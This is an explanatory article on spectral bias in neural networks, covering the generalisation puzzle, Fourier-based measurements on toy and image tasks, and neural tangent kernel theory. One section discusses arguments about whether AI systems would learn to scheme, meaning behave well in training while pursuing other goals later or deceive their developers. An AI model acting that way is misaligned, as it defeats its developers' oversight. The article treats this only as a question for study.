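# Spectral bias in neural networks and what it can show about what models learn

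## What spectral bias is and what people infer from it

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part, sometimes long before. Two groups of machine-learning researchers described it in 2018, one of which called it the "frequency principle". Researchers have since used it to explain why networks do well on data they weren't trained on and, more speculatively, to argue about whether future AI systems would deceive the people who train them.

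A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the right answers for a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, is to compute the error on these examples, find which small change to each parameter would lower it, make those changes, and repeat, often many thousands of times. The error on these examples is the training error. The error on new examples from the same source, not used in training, is the test error. A network generalises when it does about as well on new examples as on the training examples.

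### The generalisation puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed with a simple experiment that the reason networks generalise is less obvious than it may seem. They trained an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, trucks and so on). With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then gave the training images random labels and trained the same network in the same way. It again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored only 9.78% on the test images, about the same as random guessing.

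The two runs differed only in their labels, which is awkward for classical statistical learning theory. The theory guarantees good generalisation when the learner can choose from only a limited set of functions. If that set is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the real ones is evidence of a real pattern. A network that can memorise random labels has no such limit, so its perfect training score is not by itself evidence of a pattern. Standard precautions against memorising, such as penalising large parameters and training on randomly cropped copies of the images, don't explain most of the generalisation either. When Zhang and colleagues added both, test accuracy on the true labels rose from 85.75% to 89.05%.

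Many functions agree with the true labels on every training image, and a great many of those are useless on any other image, so something makes ordinary training find functions that generalize. Training can reach the useless ones too. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded bad performance on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on the test set, and their parameters were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds.

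Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learner has one, because the data never determine what the function does between the data points, and no inductive bias suits every problem. To explain why networks generalise, we have to describe the functions they favour without referring to test error, and then show why those functions do well. Saying only that networks favour functions that generalise would be circular. One candidate is to describe the functions by their frequency.

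### Splitting a function into waves

Take a function of one variable, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. Under mild conditions one can write it as a sum of sine waves:

$$f(x) = \sum_k A_k \sin(2\pi k x + \varphi_k)$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles a wave completes over the interval, the amplitude $A_k$ is its height, and the phase $\varphi_k$ sets where in its cycle it starts. Each term is a Fourier component of the function. Small values of $k$ are enough to represent slow, smooth variation, but jumps, corners and rapid fluctuations require large ones.

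Suppose a network is trained to fit the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, $\sin(2\pi \cdot 4x) + \sin(2\pi \cdot 14x)$, and its output starts near zero everywhere. Its residual, the difference between its current output and the target, is then the target with the sign reversed. The mean squared error is 1, and each wave contributes half of it. If the output later becomes $\sin(2\pi \cdot 4x)$, the slow wave is gone from the residual, the fast one remains at full height, and the error has fallen to one half. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a mixture of these two frequencies in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. The network fitted the slow wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function only after about 22,000.

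Spectral bias is a neural network's tendency during training to fit the low-frequency components of its target before the high-frequency ones. The term describes the order of fitting, so a network with a strong spectral bias can still fit the fast wave eventually, as Basri and colleagues' network did. Frequency here means how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, measured in a stated set of input coordinates. When the inputs are photographs, this is different from how fine the detail in a picture is.

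The same two waves show how the order of learning might affect generalisation. Suppose the training data are only ten points, at $x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$. Between neighbouring points the fast wave makes exactly one cycle more than the slow wave, so the two have the same value at all ten points and either one fits the data perfectly. An idealised learner that reaches the slow wave first has no residual left to correct, so it stays there. Its test error then depends on which wave generated the data, even though the training data and the bias are the same either way. The error is zero if the slow wave generated the data, but if the fast wave did, the mean squared test error is 1, twice that of a flat line at zero.

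### Why its discoverers linked it to generalisation

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues gave the effect its usual name, spectral bias, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), which first circulated in June 2018. Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), posted that July. The two groups worked independently, and both started from the question of why networks that can memorise anything still generalise.

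Rahaman and colleagues suggested that training by gradient descent reaches functions of low complexity sooner, and that low frequency is a measurable kind of low complexity. They offered their results as a first step towards making precise an earlier finding by Devansh Arpit and others that deep networks learn simple patterns in the data first.

Xu and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, and the ten-point example is a small case of it. A finite training set determines a function only up to some highest frequency, and training tends to keep the network's components above that limit small. Natural signals such as images and sounds also have little power at high frequencies, so keeping these components small is a good default. They explained the benefit of early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is perfect, in a similar way. Noise in the training data distorts the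 weak high-frequency components most, and the network fits those last, so stopping early leaves out much of the noise.

This explanation depends on one claim about networks and another about the world, and it fails if either is false. Xu and colleagues recognised this, predicting that a network would generalise badly whenever the target had a large component above the frequency limit set by the data.

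### The steps of the inference

People often draw two conclusions from spectral bias. The first is that networks generalise because they are biased towards smooth functions. The second is that AI systems will not learn to scheme (behave well in training to get the chance to pursue other goals later), because scheming would require sharp changes of behaviour in response to subtle cues.

Researchers are usually cautious about what they infer from spectral bias. Basri and colleagues wrote that their results "help to explain" why networks generalise, and Belrose and Pope wrote that the evidence on inductive biases "points against" scheming. Still, both arguments have the same form: networks favour low-frequency functions, so this network will, or will not, learn some particular thing. Getting from that premise to the conclusion takes up to six steps.

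1. Someone measured the bias. With a target made of sine waves this is straightforward. With images the full Fourier transform is out of reach, and Xu and colleagues measured frequency along a single direction through the data instead.

2. The bias follows from theory. A theorem can carry the result to networks that nobody has measured, provided they meet its conditions. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, proved results for the early, middle and late stages of training that cover networks of many layers and a large class of error measures. Basri and colleagues derived something sharper, a prediction of how long each frequency takes to learn, but for shallow, enormously wide networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

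3. "Frequency" means something for the inputs at hand. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the underlying bias is towards the main patterns of variation in the dataset, and that low frequencies come first only where they are those patterns. Its toy example has input features centred on some other frequency, and there the network learns components near that frequency before the low ones. If this is right, "low frequency first" is partly a fact about how somebody chose to represent the data.

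4. The bias holds for this network. Xu and colleagues usually started training from small random parameters. When they started from large ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in place of 0.1, they could no longer see a clear order of learning. The network still fitted its training data well, and it generalised badly. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that the strength of the bias depends heavily on the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that each unit of the network applies.

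5. The order of learning affects the final function and its test error. If training runs until every example fits, the order in which the components arrived makes no difference to the outputs at the training points. It can matter if training stops early, or through what the network does between the points. Whether it then lowers the test error depends on the target. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, press this point against explanations that appeal to simplicity in general. Classical theory has theorems that connect a limited stock of functions with good generalisation; for the smoothness of a single function they know of no comparable theorem. A preference for smooth functions is on their view a substantive assumption about the problem, and calling it "simplicity" makes it look like a principle of method.

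6. The behaviour in question is high-frequency (or low-frequency, if the conclusion is that the network will learn it). For a sine wave one reads the frequency off the formula. For a behaviour such as deceiving one's developers whenever it is safe to do so, someone must first say what the inputs are, how far apart two of them lie, and how much the output changes from one to the other.

Not every argument needs all six steps. Someone who has measured the bias on the network in question, on a comparable task, does not need a theorem. A prediction about what a network will have learned early in training does not need most of the fifth step, since it concerns only the order of learning. But every step an argument does need must hold. If four independent steps each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 41%. A conclusion may still be true when the argument for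 it fails. Networks do usually generalise on natural images, but that is not evidence that spectral bias is the reason.

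## Measuring which frequencies a network learns first

The most direct way to measure spectral bias is to use a target with known frequencies. The experimenter adds up a few sine waves, trains a network on points from the resulting curve, and checks at regular intervals during training how much of each wave the network has learned.

### Sine waves in one dimension

The tool for the checking is the discrete Fourier transform. It takes a list of evenly spaced values of a curve $h$ and returns a complex number $\hat h_k$ for each frequency $k$. The size of this number gives the amplitude of the wave and its angle gives the phase. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, compared the transform of the network's output $h$ with that of the target $f$:

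$$\Delta(k) = \frac{|\hat h_k - \hat f_k|}{|\hat f_k|}$$

This relative error is 1 when the network's output contains none of the wave and 0 when it contains the wave exactly. Their target was $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$, sampled at 201 points, and their network had a single hidden layer of 8,000 units. The error fell very fast at the lowest frequency, much more slowly at the middle one, and last at the highest. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) still introduces the effect with this example.

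The training error alone would hide much of this because it sums the error across all frequencies. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* notes that the high-frequency part of the residual often stays sizeable after the training error has nearly stopped falling.

Rahaman and colleagues ran a harder version with ten waves, at frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, over the interval from 0 to 1. They took 200 evenly spaced samples and trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer. The units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the network for 80,000 steps, using all 200 samples at each step so that random selection of examples could not affect the order in which the network learned the frequencies. Every 100 steps they took the transform of the output and divided the size of each wave by its amplitude in the target. They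 averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases.

They ran this experiment twice. In the first setting, all ten waves had amplitude 1. In the second, the amplitude rose with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network fitted the low frequencies first in both settings. The second result is more informative because a wave of amplitude $A$ contributes $A^2/2$ to the mean squared error, so the fastest wave accounted for a hundred times as much of the initial error as the slowest. If gradient descent simply removed the largest error first, the network should have fitted the high frequencies first in that setting.

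Xu and colleagues had run a similar check in their first paper, with the target $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$. They also rounded the target's values to multiples of 2, which turns the smooth curve into a staircase, and the network still learned the main frequencies from low to high.

Rahaman and colleagues' measure is slightly less strict than the relative error, since a wave with the right amplitude but the wrong phase would count as learned. They also computed the Fourier transform from the network's outputs at the 200 training points, so their plots show the order in which the network fits its data but not what it does between those points.

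Methods that improve their answer bit by bit differ in which frequencies they get right first. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu and colleagues solved the same differential equation (Poisson's equation in one dimension) with a network and with the Jacobi method, a classical technique that refines a guess by repeated local averaging. The network got the low frequencies right first and the Jacobi method got the high ones right first, so the measurement can detect either order.

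### Disturbing a trained network

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily a trained network loses each frequency. They trained the network on waves of equal amplitude with frequencies from 10 to 50 until it converged. Then they moved its parameters in a random direction and took the transform of the output again, repeating this for 100 directions and a range of distances. Small disturbances removed the high frequencies but left the low ones largely intact.

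They interpret this to mean that a network has to coordinate its parameters precisely to produce fast variation. They also argue mathematically that, for a network of fixed size with bounded parameters, the share of parameter settings giving any noticeable component above frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$. This evidence differs from the training runs because it concerns how much of the parameter space high-frequency functions take up, and a learner could in principle find a small region quickly. Still, it gives a reason to expect the results of the training runs.

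### Why images need another method

None of this carries over directly to photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 input coordinates. A grid with only two values per coordinate would have $2^{3072}$ points, a 925-digit number that is far too large to compute over. The target also has no well-defined transform over the whole space, because almost every point on such a grid is an image of static, which has no correct label.

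Researchers therefore use measurements that don't require the full transform. Xu and colleagues' first method used a single direction, the one in which the training images vary most. They replaced each image with its position along that direction, then took a one-dimensional transform of the labels and of the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the relative errors fell first at low frequencies and later at higher ones. They report similar results in other directions but acknowledge that nobody could check every direction that might matter.

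To make up for this they developed a second method, which covers all directions at once but separates only two bands. It blurs the labels. Each image's label $y_i$ is replaced by a weighted average of the labels of all the images, in which nearby images count for more:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j y_j \, e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/2\delta}$$

Here $|x_i - x_j|$ is the distance between two images, $\delta$ sets how far the blur reaches, and $C_i$ makes the weights add up to 1. The blurred labels are the low-frequency part, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. Xu and colleagues split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the low-frequency and high-frequency errors during training, for many values of $\delta$. The low-frequency error fell much faster in each of the networks they tried, which included VGG16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier.

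### Adding waves to the labels

Rahaman and colleagues went about it differently. They could not read the frequencies off an image classifier, so they put a known frequency into its training labels and watched when the network learned it. They took two classes of MNIST digits, labelled 0 and 1, and added to each label a wave

$$\beta \sin(k\|x\|)$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image treated as a list of 784 pixel values. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise and $k$ its frequency. They trained on the noisy labels and measured the error on held-out images with clean labels.

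Low-frequency noise did lasting damage, which grew with the amount of noise. High-frequency noise barely affected the best score the network reached, but it made the held-out error fall early in training and then rise again, and this dip became more pronounced as the frequency increased. The natural explanation is that the network learned the true distinction between the digits before it learned the noise.

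To check this, Rahaman and colleagues split the network's function into components. Instead of sine waves, they used the eigenfunctions of a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two images are. Eigenfunctions are patterns over the dataset that the kernel only rescales, and they can be ranked from slowly to rapidly varying. The network matched the true labels at about the 200th training step, exactly when its error against the clean labels was lowest, and learned the rapidly varying noise afterwards. The clean labels belonged to the training images, so this minimum shows when the network began to fit the noise, but not how well it would do on new images.

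Xu and colleagues objected that adding noise contaminates the labels, and that the test covered only one modest fully connected network with squared error, while most classifiers use cross-entropy instead. Their own methods leave the labels unchanged, but the noise test lets the experimenter control the strength and frequency of the noise separately.

### Measurements on modern image classifiers

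In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) extended the noise test to networks with many classes and added a test that needs no noise. They used six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ten pretrained networks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

For the noise test they drew on label smoothing, a technique that takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly. If $y$ is the original label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the new label is

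$$\bar y = (1 - S)\,y + \frac{S}{10}$$

where $S$ varies from image to image as a wave in $\|x\|$, much as in the MNIST experiment. They then computed the held-out error against the clean labels minus the held-out error against the noisy ones. The lowest value of this difference during training served as a score, and a higher score meant that the network took up the noise more readily.

All six CIFAR-10 networks showed spectral bias. They fitted waves of low enough frequency almost at once, but had still not learned those of high enough frequency after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily than narrower ones of the same design, and a stronger penalty on large parameters delayed the learning of high frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also varied the wave along chosen directions, and found that the networks learned it most easily when it followed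 the coarse patterns common in natural images.

The noise test requires training a network from scratch for each measurement, and because it alters the training labels, it is a poor way to study how the training data affect the function. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore also measured trained networks along paths between images. They gradually blended the pixels of one test image into those of another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the probability the network assigned to every class at each step. They then took the Fourier transform of these probabilities along the path and computed the share of the total magnitude at frequencies above one cycle per 20 steps.

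They treated two kinds of path separately. Within-class paths join two images of the same class, such as two cats, and between-class paths join images of different classes. They used 2,000 within-class and 9,000 between-class paths from CIFAR-10, and 50,000 within-class and 1,000 between-class paths from ImageNet. To check the method, they applied it to artificial functions with waves of known frequency, and the measured share rose with the frequency, as it should.

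On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of path moved in opposite directions. As training went on, the networks' outputs became higher-frequency on between-class paths and lower-frequency on within-class paths. The gap also widened with nearly everything that raised test accuracy:

- a better network design (accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 95.8% across the six);
- more training images;
- more effective data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images;
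- self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design learns from the outputs of the first.

Mixup, a kind of augmentation that blends pairs of training images, widened the gap when used in small amounts but narrowed it in large amounts.

On ImageNet, the gap between the two kinds of path grew during training in all ten networks. The within-class frequency fell in some, such as the ResNets (a standard family of convolutional networks), but rose in the two CoAtNets, which combine convolution with the attention mechanism used in language models. Most of the networks also had higher frequencies within classes whose images look less alike, though the CoAtNets showed no clear pattern.

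### Is a smoother function a better one?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, changes that improve accuracy tend to produce higher frequencies overall but lower ones near examples from each class. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that networks generalise because they prefer smooth functions. The smoothest classifier gives the same answer to every image and scores 10% on CIFAR-10. A good classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a truck, and it has to do so quickly if the two classes lie close together. Smoothness can therefore help only where the correct answer stays the same.

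Even that weaker claim needs care, because accuracy itself produces part of the pattern. If errors at the two ends of a path are independent, the weakest CIFAR-10 network classifies both ends of a within-class path correctly about 80% of the time, and the strongest about 92%. A more accurate network will therefore give matching answers at the ends of more within-class paths, and different answers at the ends of more between-class paths, however smooth it is in general. We would expect accuracy to correlate with the gap even if smoothness did not contribute to accuracy.

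Another problem with the between-class figures is that a discrete Fourier transform treats the path as one period of a repeating signal. When the answers at the two ends differ, the repeated signal contains a jump, which requires high frequencies. On a path of 100 images, a probability that rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line scores slightly higher on this measure than one that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along. A high score therefore shows that the answer changed, but it is weak evidence of a sharp boundary between the classes.

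The CoAtNets are a counterexample to the weaker claim, at least as a general law. Their outputs became less smooth within classes as they trained, yet their highest accuracy, 81.7%, equals the best of any ImageNet network in the study. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes are more varied than those of CIFAR-10 and so may require a more complicated function. If so, the best amount of smoothness depends on the classes.

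A similar result holds for image frequency, which is how fine the detail in a picture is. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found no meaningful correlation between a bias towards coarse detail and most aspects of generalisation, while sensitivity to fine detail correlated with generalisation moderately to strongly. Image frequency is a different quantity, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the results about paths, but it is a reason not to assume that "low-frequency" means "better" in either sense.

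### Errors to look for

Too few samples can make a fast wave look like a slow one, as in the ten-point example. Evenly spaced samples can resolve a wave only if there are more than two per cycle. Rahaman and colleagues had four per cycle for their fastest wave, which is enough.

Xu and colleagues give a more serious case, the parity function, which multiplies together ten inputs, each either 1 or −1, so that changing any one of them reverses the sign of the output. Over all 1,024 possible inputs, the function has almost no low-frequency content. But when they drew 200 inputs at random for training, the transform of that sample had substantial low frequencies. The network fitted these and generalised badly. Someone who took the transform only at the training points would have seen low frequencies learned first and might have missed that they were artefacts of the sample. With a synthetic target,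 researchers can check for this by evaluating the network on many more points than it trained on.

The effect of amplitude is easy to mistake for the effect of frequency. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the low-frequency components are also the largest, at least along the directions that Xu and colleagues examined, so a network that learned the largest components first would look the same as one that learned the lowest frequencies first. Dividing each error by the size of its component puts the errors on a common scale, but larger components still contribute more to the training error and so have more influence on the parameters. The experiments with rising amplitudes rule out amplitude as the explanation for one-dimensional curves. For images, the best evidence comes from label noise, because the experimenter can change its frequency while holding its strength fixed. Dividing by size can also make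 a negligible error look like a failure to learn when a component is barely present in the target, because the denominator is tiny. This is one reason to follow only the main peaks, as Xu and colleagues did.

A proxy can also measure a different quantity from the one intended. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) scores a network by the share of its sensitivity that falls on coarse image detail, on the grounds that the function itself can't be measured directly. Using a share is sensible, because otherwise a network that responds weakly to everything would look like one biased toward simple functions. But the score measures which parts of an image affect the output, and a network that responds only to coarse detail can still change its output abruptly.

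Finally, a path shows only part of the function. A function of two inputs can oscillate fifty times along one axis and stay constant along the other, and a path along the second axis would show no variation. In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' networks, the trend over training had opposite signs on the two kinds of path. Their paths also run through blends of two photographs, which the network would rarely receive in use. What counts as "high frequency" also depends on the units. Their cut-off of one cycle per 20 steps corresponds to one cycle per 20 units of pixel distance on CIFAR-10 but one per 140 on ImageNet, where the steps are seven times as long. And when the data lie on a curve that winds through the input space, as in another of Rahaman and colleagues' experiments, a wave with a high frequency along the curve can have a low frequency in the surrounding space.

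## Deriving the order of learning from the neural tangent kernel

Gradient descent is defined without reference to frequency, but for very wide networks one can calculate the order in which it removes frequencies from the residual and roughly how long each one takes. The calculation follows the network's outputs during training instead of its parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the main tool for this in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

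### From parameters to outputs

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the random parameters it starts with. As long as the parameters stay close to $\theta_0$, the output changes almost in proportion to them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ is a list with one number per parameter, giving the change in the output on $x$ per unit change in that parameter. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, so this step is called linearising the network, although the output can still be a very wiggly function of $x$. The approximation is good for wide networks because their output adds up contributions from a great many units, so a tiny change in each is enough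 to change the output a lot.

Suppose gradient descent now corrects the output on one training example $x'$. It moves each parameter in proportion to that parameter's entry in $\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. The effect on the output for some other input $x$ is then proportional to

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x')$, measures how much training on $x'$ changes the network's output on $x$, with zero meaning no change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers get wider, the kernel approaches a fixed formula that depends on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting parameters, but not on the particular random draw. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training.

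### How each part of the residual shrinks

Take training examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with targets $y_j$, and let $r_j = f(x_j) - y_j$ be the residual on example $j$. The loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rate $-\sum_j r_j \nabla f(x_j)$, and the dot product of this with $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the rate at which the output on $x_i$ changes. The targets don't move, so the residual changes at the same rate:

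$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j$$

Here $t$ is the learning rate (the size of each step) times the number of steps.

Each residual's rate of change depends on all the others, but a change of variables separates the equations. If there are two examples, with $K = 1$ between each example and itself and $K = 0.9$ between the two, adding their equations gives $d(r_1+r_2)/dt = -1.9\,(r_1+r_2)$, and subtracting them gives $d(r_1-r_2)/dt = -0.1\,(r_1-r_2)$. The sum therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as the difference. The network quickly learns what the two examples have in common, but takes much longer to learn to treat them differently. This is a simple case of spectral bias, since a high-frequency function gives different outputs for similar inputs.

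With $n$ examples there are $n$ such patterns. Each is an eigenvector of the table of kernel values, and the factor $\lambda_i$ by which the kernel rescales it is its eigenvalue. (With data filling a continuous space, the patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions.) If $c_i$ is the part of the residual that lies along pattern $i$, then

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i c_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

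A part shrinks to 5% of its initial size when $\lambda_i t$ reaches about 3. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 gets there at $t = 3$, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes a hundred times as long, until $t = 300$. At $t = 3$ the slower pattern still has 97% of its initial size. The initial size $c_i(0)$ does not affect the rate, which fits Rahaman and colleagues' result with rising amplitudes.

Jacot and colleagues checked this on 512 MNIST digits. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading pattern was almost constant across the digits, so a network should learn the overall level of its target about 42 times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. They then chose a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second pattern. In theory, the output should move straight towards such a target. The outputs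 of networks 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units wide all nearly did so, and wider networks strayed less. The narrower networks seemed to converge faster than the theory predicts, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

### Why the patterns are waves

The network learns patterns in order of eigenvalue, whatever they look like. Showing that these patterns are waves, and so have frequencies, requires an assumption about the data. If every input has length 1, the inputs lie on a sphere (or a circle, if there are two input coordinates). A fully connected network with random starting parameters has no preferred direction, so its kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. If the data also cover the sphere evenly, all points on it are equivalent.

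On the circle one can check directly that waves are eigenfunctions. Let $\theta$ now stand for an input's position on the circle. Applying the kernel to the wave $\cos k\theta$ means averaging the wave over all positions $\theta + \varphi$, weighted by $K(\varphi)$. By the formula for the cosine of a sum,

$$\int K(\varphi)\cos(k\theta+k\varphi)\,d\varphi = \cos k\theta \int K(\varphi)\cos k\varphi\,d\varphi$$

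The other term, which contains $\sin k\varphi$, cancels because $K$ has the same value at $\varphi$ and $-\varphi$. The result is the same wave multiplied by the integral on the right, which is the eigenvalue. It measures how much of a wave of frequency $k$ the kernel contains as a function of the angle. A kernel that varies smoothly with the angle contains little of the high-frequency waves, so their eigenvalues are small.

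In higher dimensions the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. Each has a degree $k$ that plays the role of frequency, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. The circle has two harmonics for each frequency above zero, and an ordinary sphere has $2k+1$ of degree $k$. The number grows quickly with dimension, and with ten input coordinates there are 68,068 harmonics of degree 10.

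### How fast the eigenvalues fall

The kernel of a ReLU network has a corner at angle zero. As two inputs move apart, their similarity drops in a straight line from the start, instead of levelling off near its peak. A corner contains some of every fast wave, in amounts that fall as $1/k^2$, and on the circle the eigenvalues fall at this rate. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved the general rule for two-layer ReLU networks with $d$ input coordinates. Apart from some eigenvalues that are exactly zero,

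$$\lambda_k \approx C\,k^{-d}$$

for large $k$, where the constant $C$ depends only on $d$. Basri and colleagues had found the same pattern by calculating eigenvalues up to frequency 1,000.

Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it grows as $k^d$. Ignoring constants, frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1 when $d = 2$, and 10 billion times as long when $d = 10$.

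The constants matter, though, and the rule is accurate only when $k$ is much larger than $d$. The formula that Basri and colleagues give for the kernel of a two-layer network allows an exact comparison:

| Input coordinates | Frequency 10 against frequency 1, by the $k^d$ rule | Same ratio from the exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 217 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 600,000 |

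With ten coordinates, the rule overstates the delay between frequency 1 and frequency 10 by a factor of more than 10,000. The exact ratio is 600,000, which is still prohibitive in practice. If learning frequency 1 took a minute, learning frequency 10 would take more than a year. The rule is close to accurate only at higher frequencies. Between frequency 100 and frequency 1,000, the exact ratio is about 7 billion.

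Basri and colleagues also measured learning times. They trained each network on a single wave at a time, using 1,001 points on the circle, and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its original value. Theory predicts that learning time grows as a power of the frequency, with an exponent of 2. They estimated exponents of 1.94 for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers. On an ordinary sphere, where theory predicts 3, they estimated 2.87 for two layers and 3.13 for ten hidden layers. They scaled the predicted curves to fit the measured times, so these experiments test only the growth rate.

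For the deep networks, the circle and the sphere were embedded in a 30-dimensional input space, yet the exponents stayed near 2 and 3. The $d$ in the formula therefore counts the dimensions the data occupy, which can be far fewer than the raw coordinates. Setting $d = 3{,}072$, the number of raw coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, would misuse the rule.

### Odd frequencies and bias terms

In most networks, each unit adds a constant, called its bias term, to its input before applying the activation function. This use of "bias" is unrelated to spectral bias. Early theoretical work left out bias terms as a simplification assumed to be harmless. Basri and colleagues showed that without them, a two-layer ReLU network of any width cannot represent odd frequencies above the first.

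The reason fits in one line. A ReLU's output can be written as

$$\max(0,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}|u|$$

Without a bias term, $u$ is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, so the $\tfrac{1}{2}u$ part is a wave of frequency 1. Switching the sign of every coordinate moves the input to the opposite side of the sphere but doesn't change $|u|$, so the $|u|$ part contains only even frequencies. The network is a sum of such units, so it can produce only frequency 1 and the even frequencies. It can't produce $\cos 3\theta$, for example, which has an odd frequency above 1 and changes sign on the opposite side of the circle.

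Basri and colleagues demonstrated this with 51 training points from $\cos 3\theta$ and a network of 2,000 hidden units. When they fixed the first layer at its random values and solved for the best second-layer weights, the network fit every point by combining even frequencies, but swung wildly between the points. Ordinary gradient descent made no significant progress even on the training points. Yet the same kind of network learns $\cos 4\theta$. The order is also slightly off at the lowest frequencies, since frequency 1 has a larger eigenvalue than a constant function.

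Adding bias terms fixes these problems. On the circle, the eigenvalues for frequencies 2, 3 and 4 are then in the ratio of roughly 7.4 to 1.5 to 1, so the network learns lower frequencies first. Without bias terms, which many theorists had thought safe to ignore, the network never learns a simple wave of frequency 3. Learning low frequencies first is therefore not a property of every ReLU network trained by gradient descent.

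### Depth makes no difference to the rate

In the kernel regime, where the NTK stays nearly constant, deeper networks do not have a weaker spectral bias, even though stacking layers lets a network build complicated functions out of simple ones. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that for ReLU networks with bias terms, the eigenvalues fall no faster than $k^{-d}$ at any depth, and gives numerical evidence that they fall at exactly this rate. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, then proved the exact rate for deep networks.

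They showed that the rate at which the eigenvalues fall depends only on how the kernel behaves for nearly identical and nearly opposite inputs. Let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. If the kernel near $u = 1$ is a polynomial in $1-u$ plus a rougher term proportional to $(1-u)^\nu$, and its behaviour near $u = -1$ does not cancel the effect of that term, the eigenvalues fall with frequency $k$ as $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$. The NTK of a two-layer ReLU network has a corner at angle zero, where $\nu = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so its eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d}$. Adding ReLU layers changes the kernel but leaves $\nu$ the same, so only the constants in the decay change. With three or more layers, the kernel also includes the odd frequencies even without bias terms.

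Bietti and Bach also classified images directly with the kernels, which amounts to training an infinitely wide network to convergence with a small regularization penalty. On MNIST, the NTK scored 98.49% with two layers and 98.46% with five. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it scored 90.65% and 90.50%.

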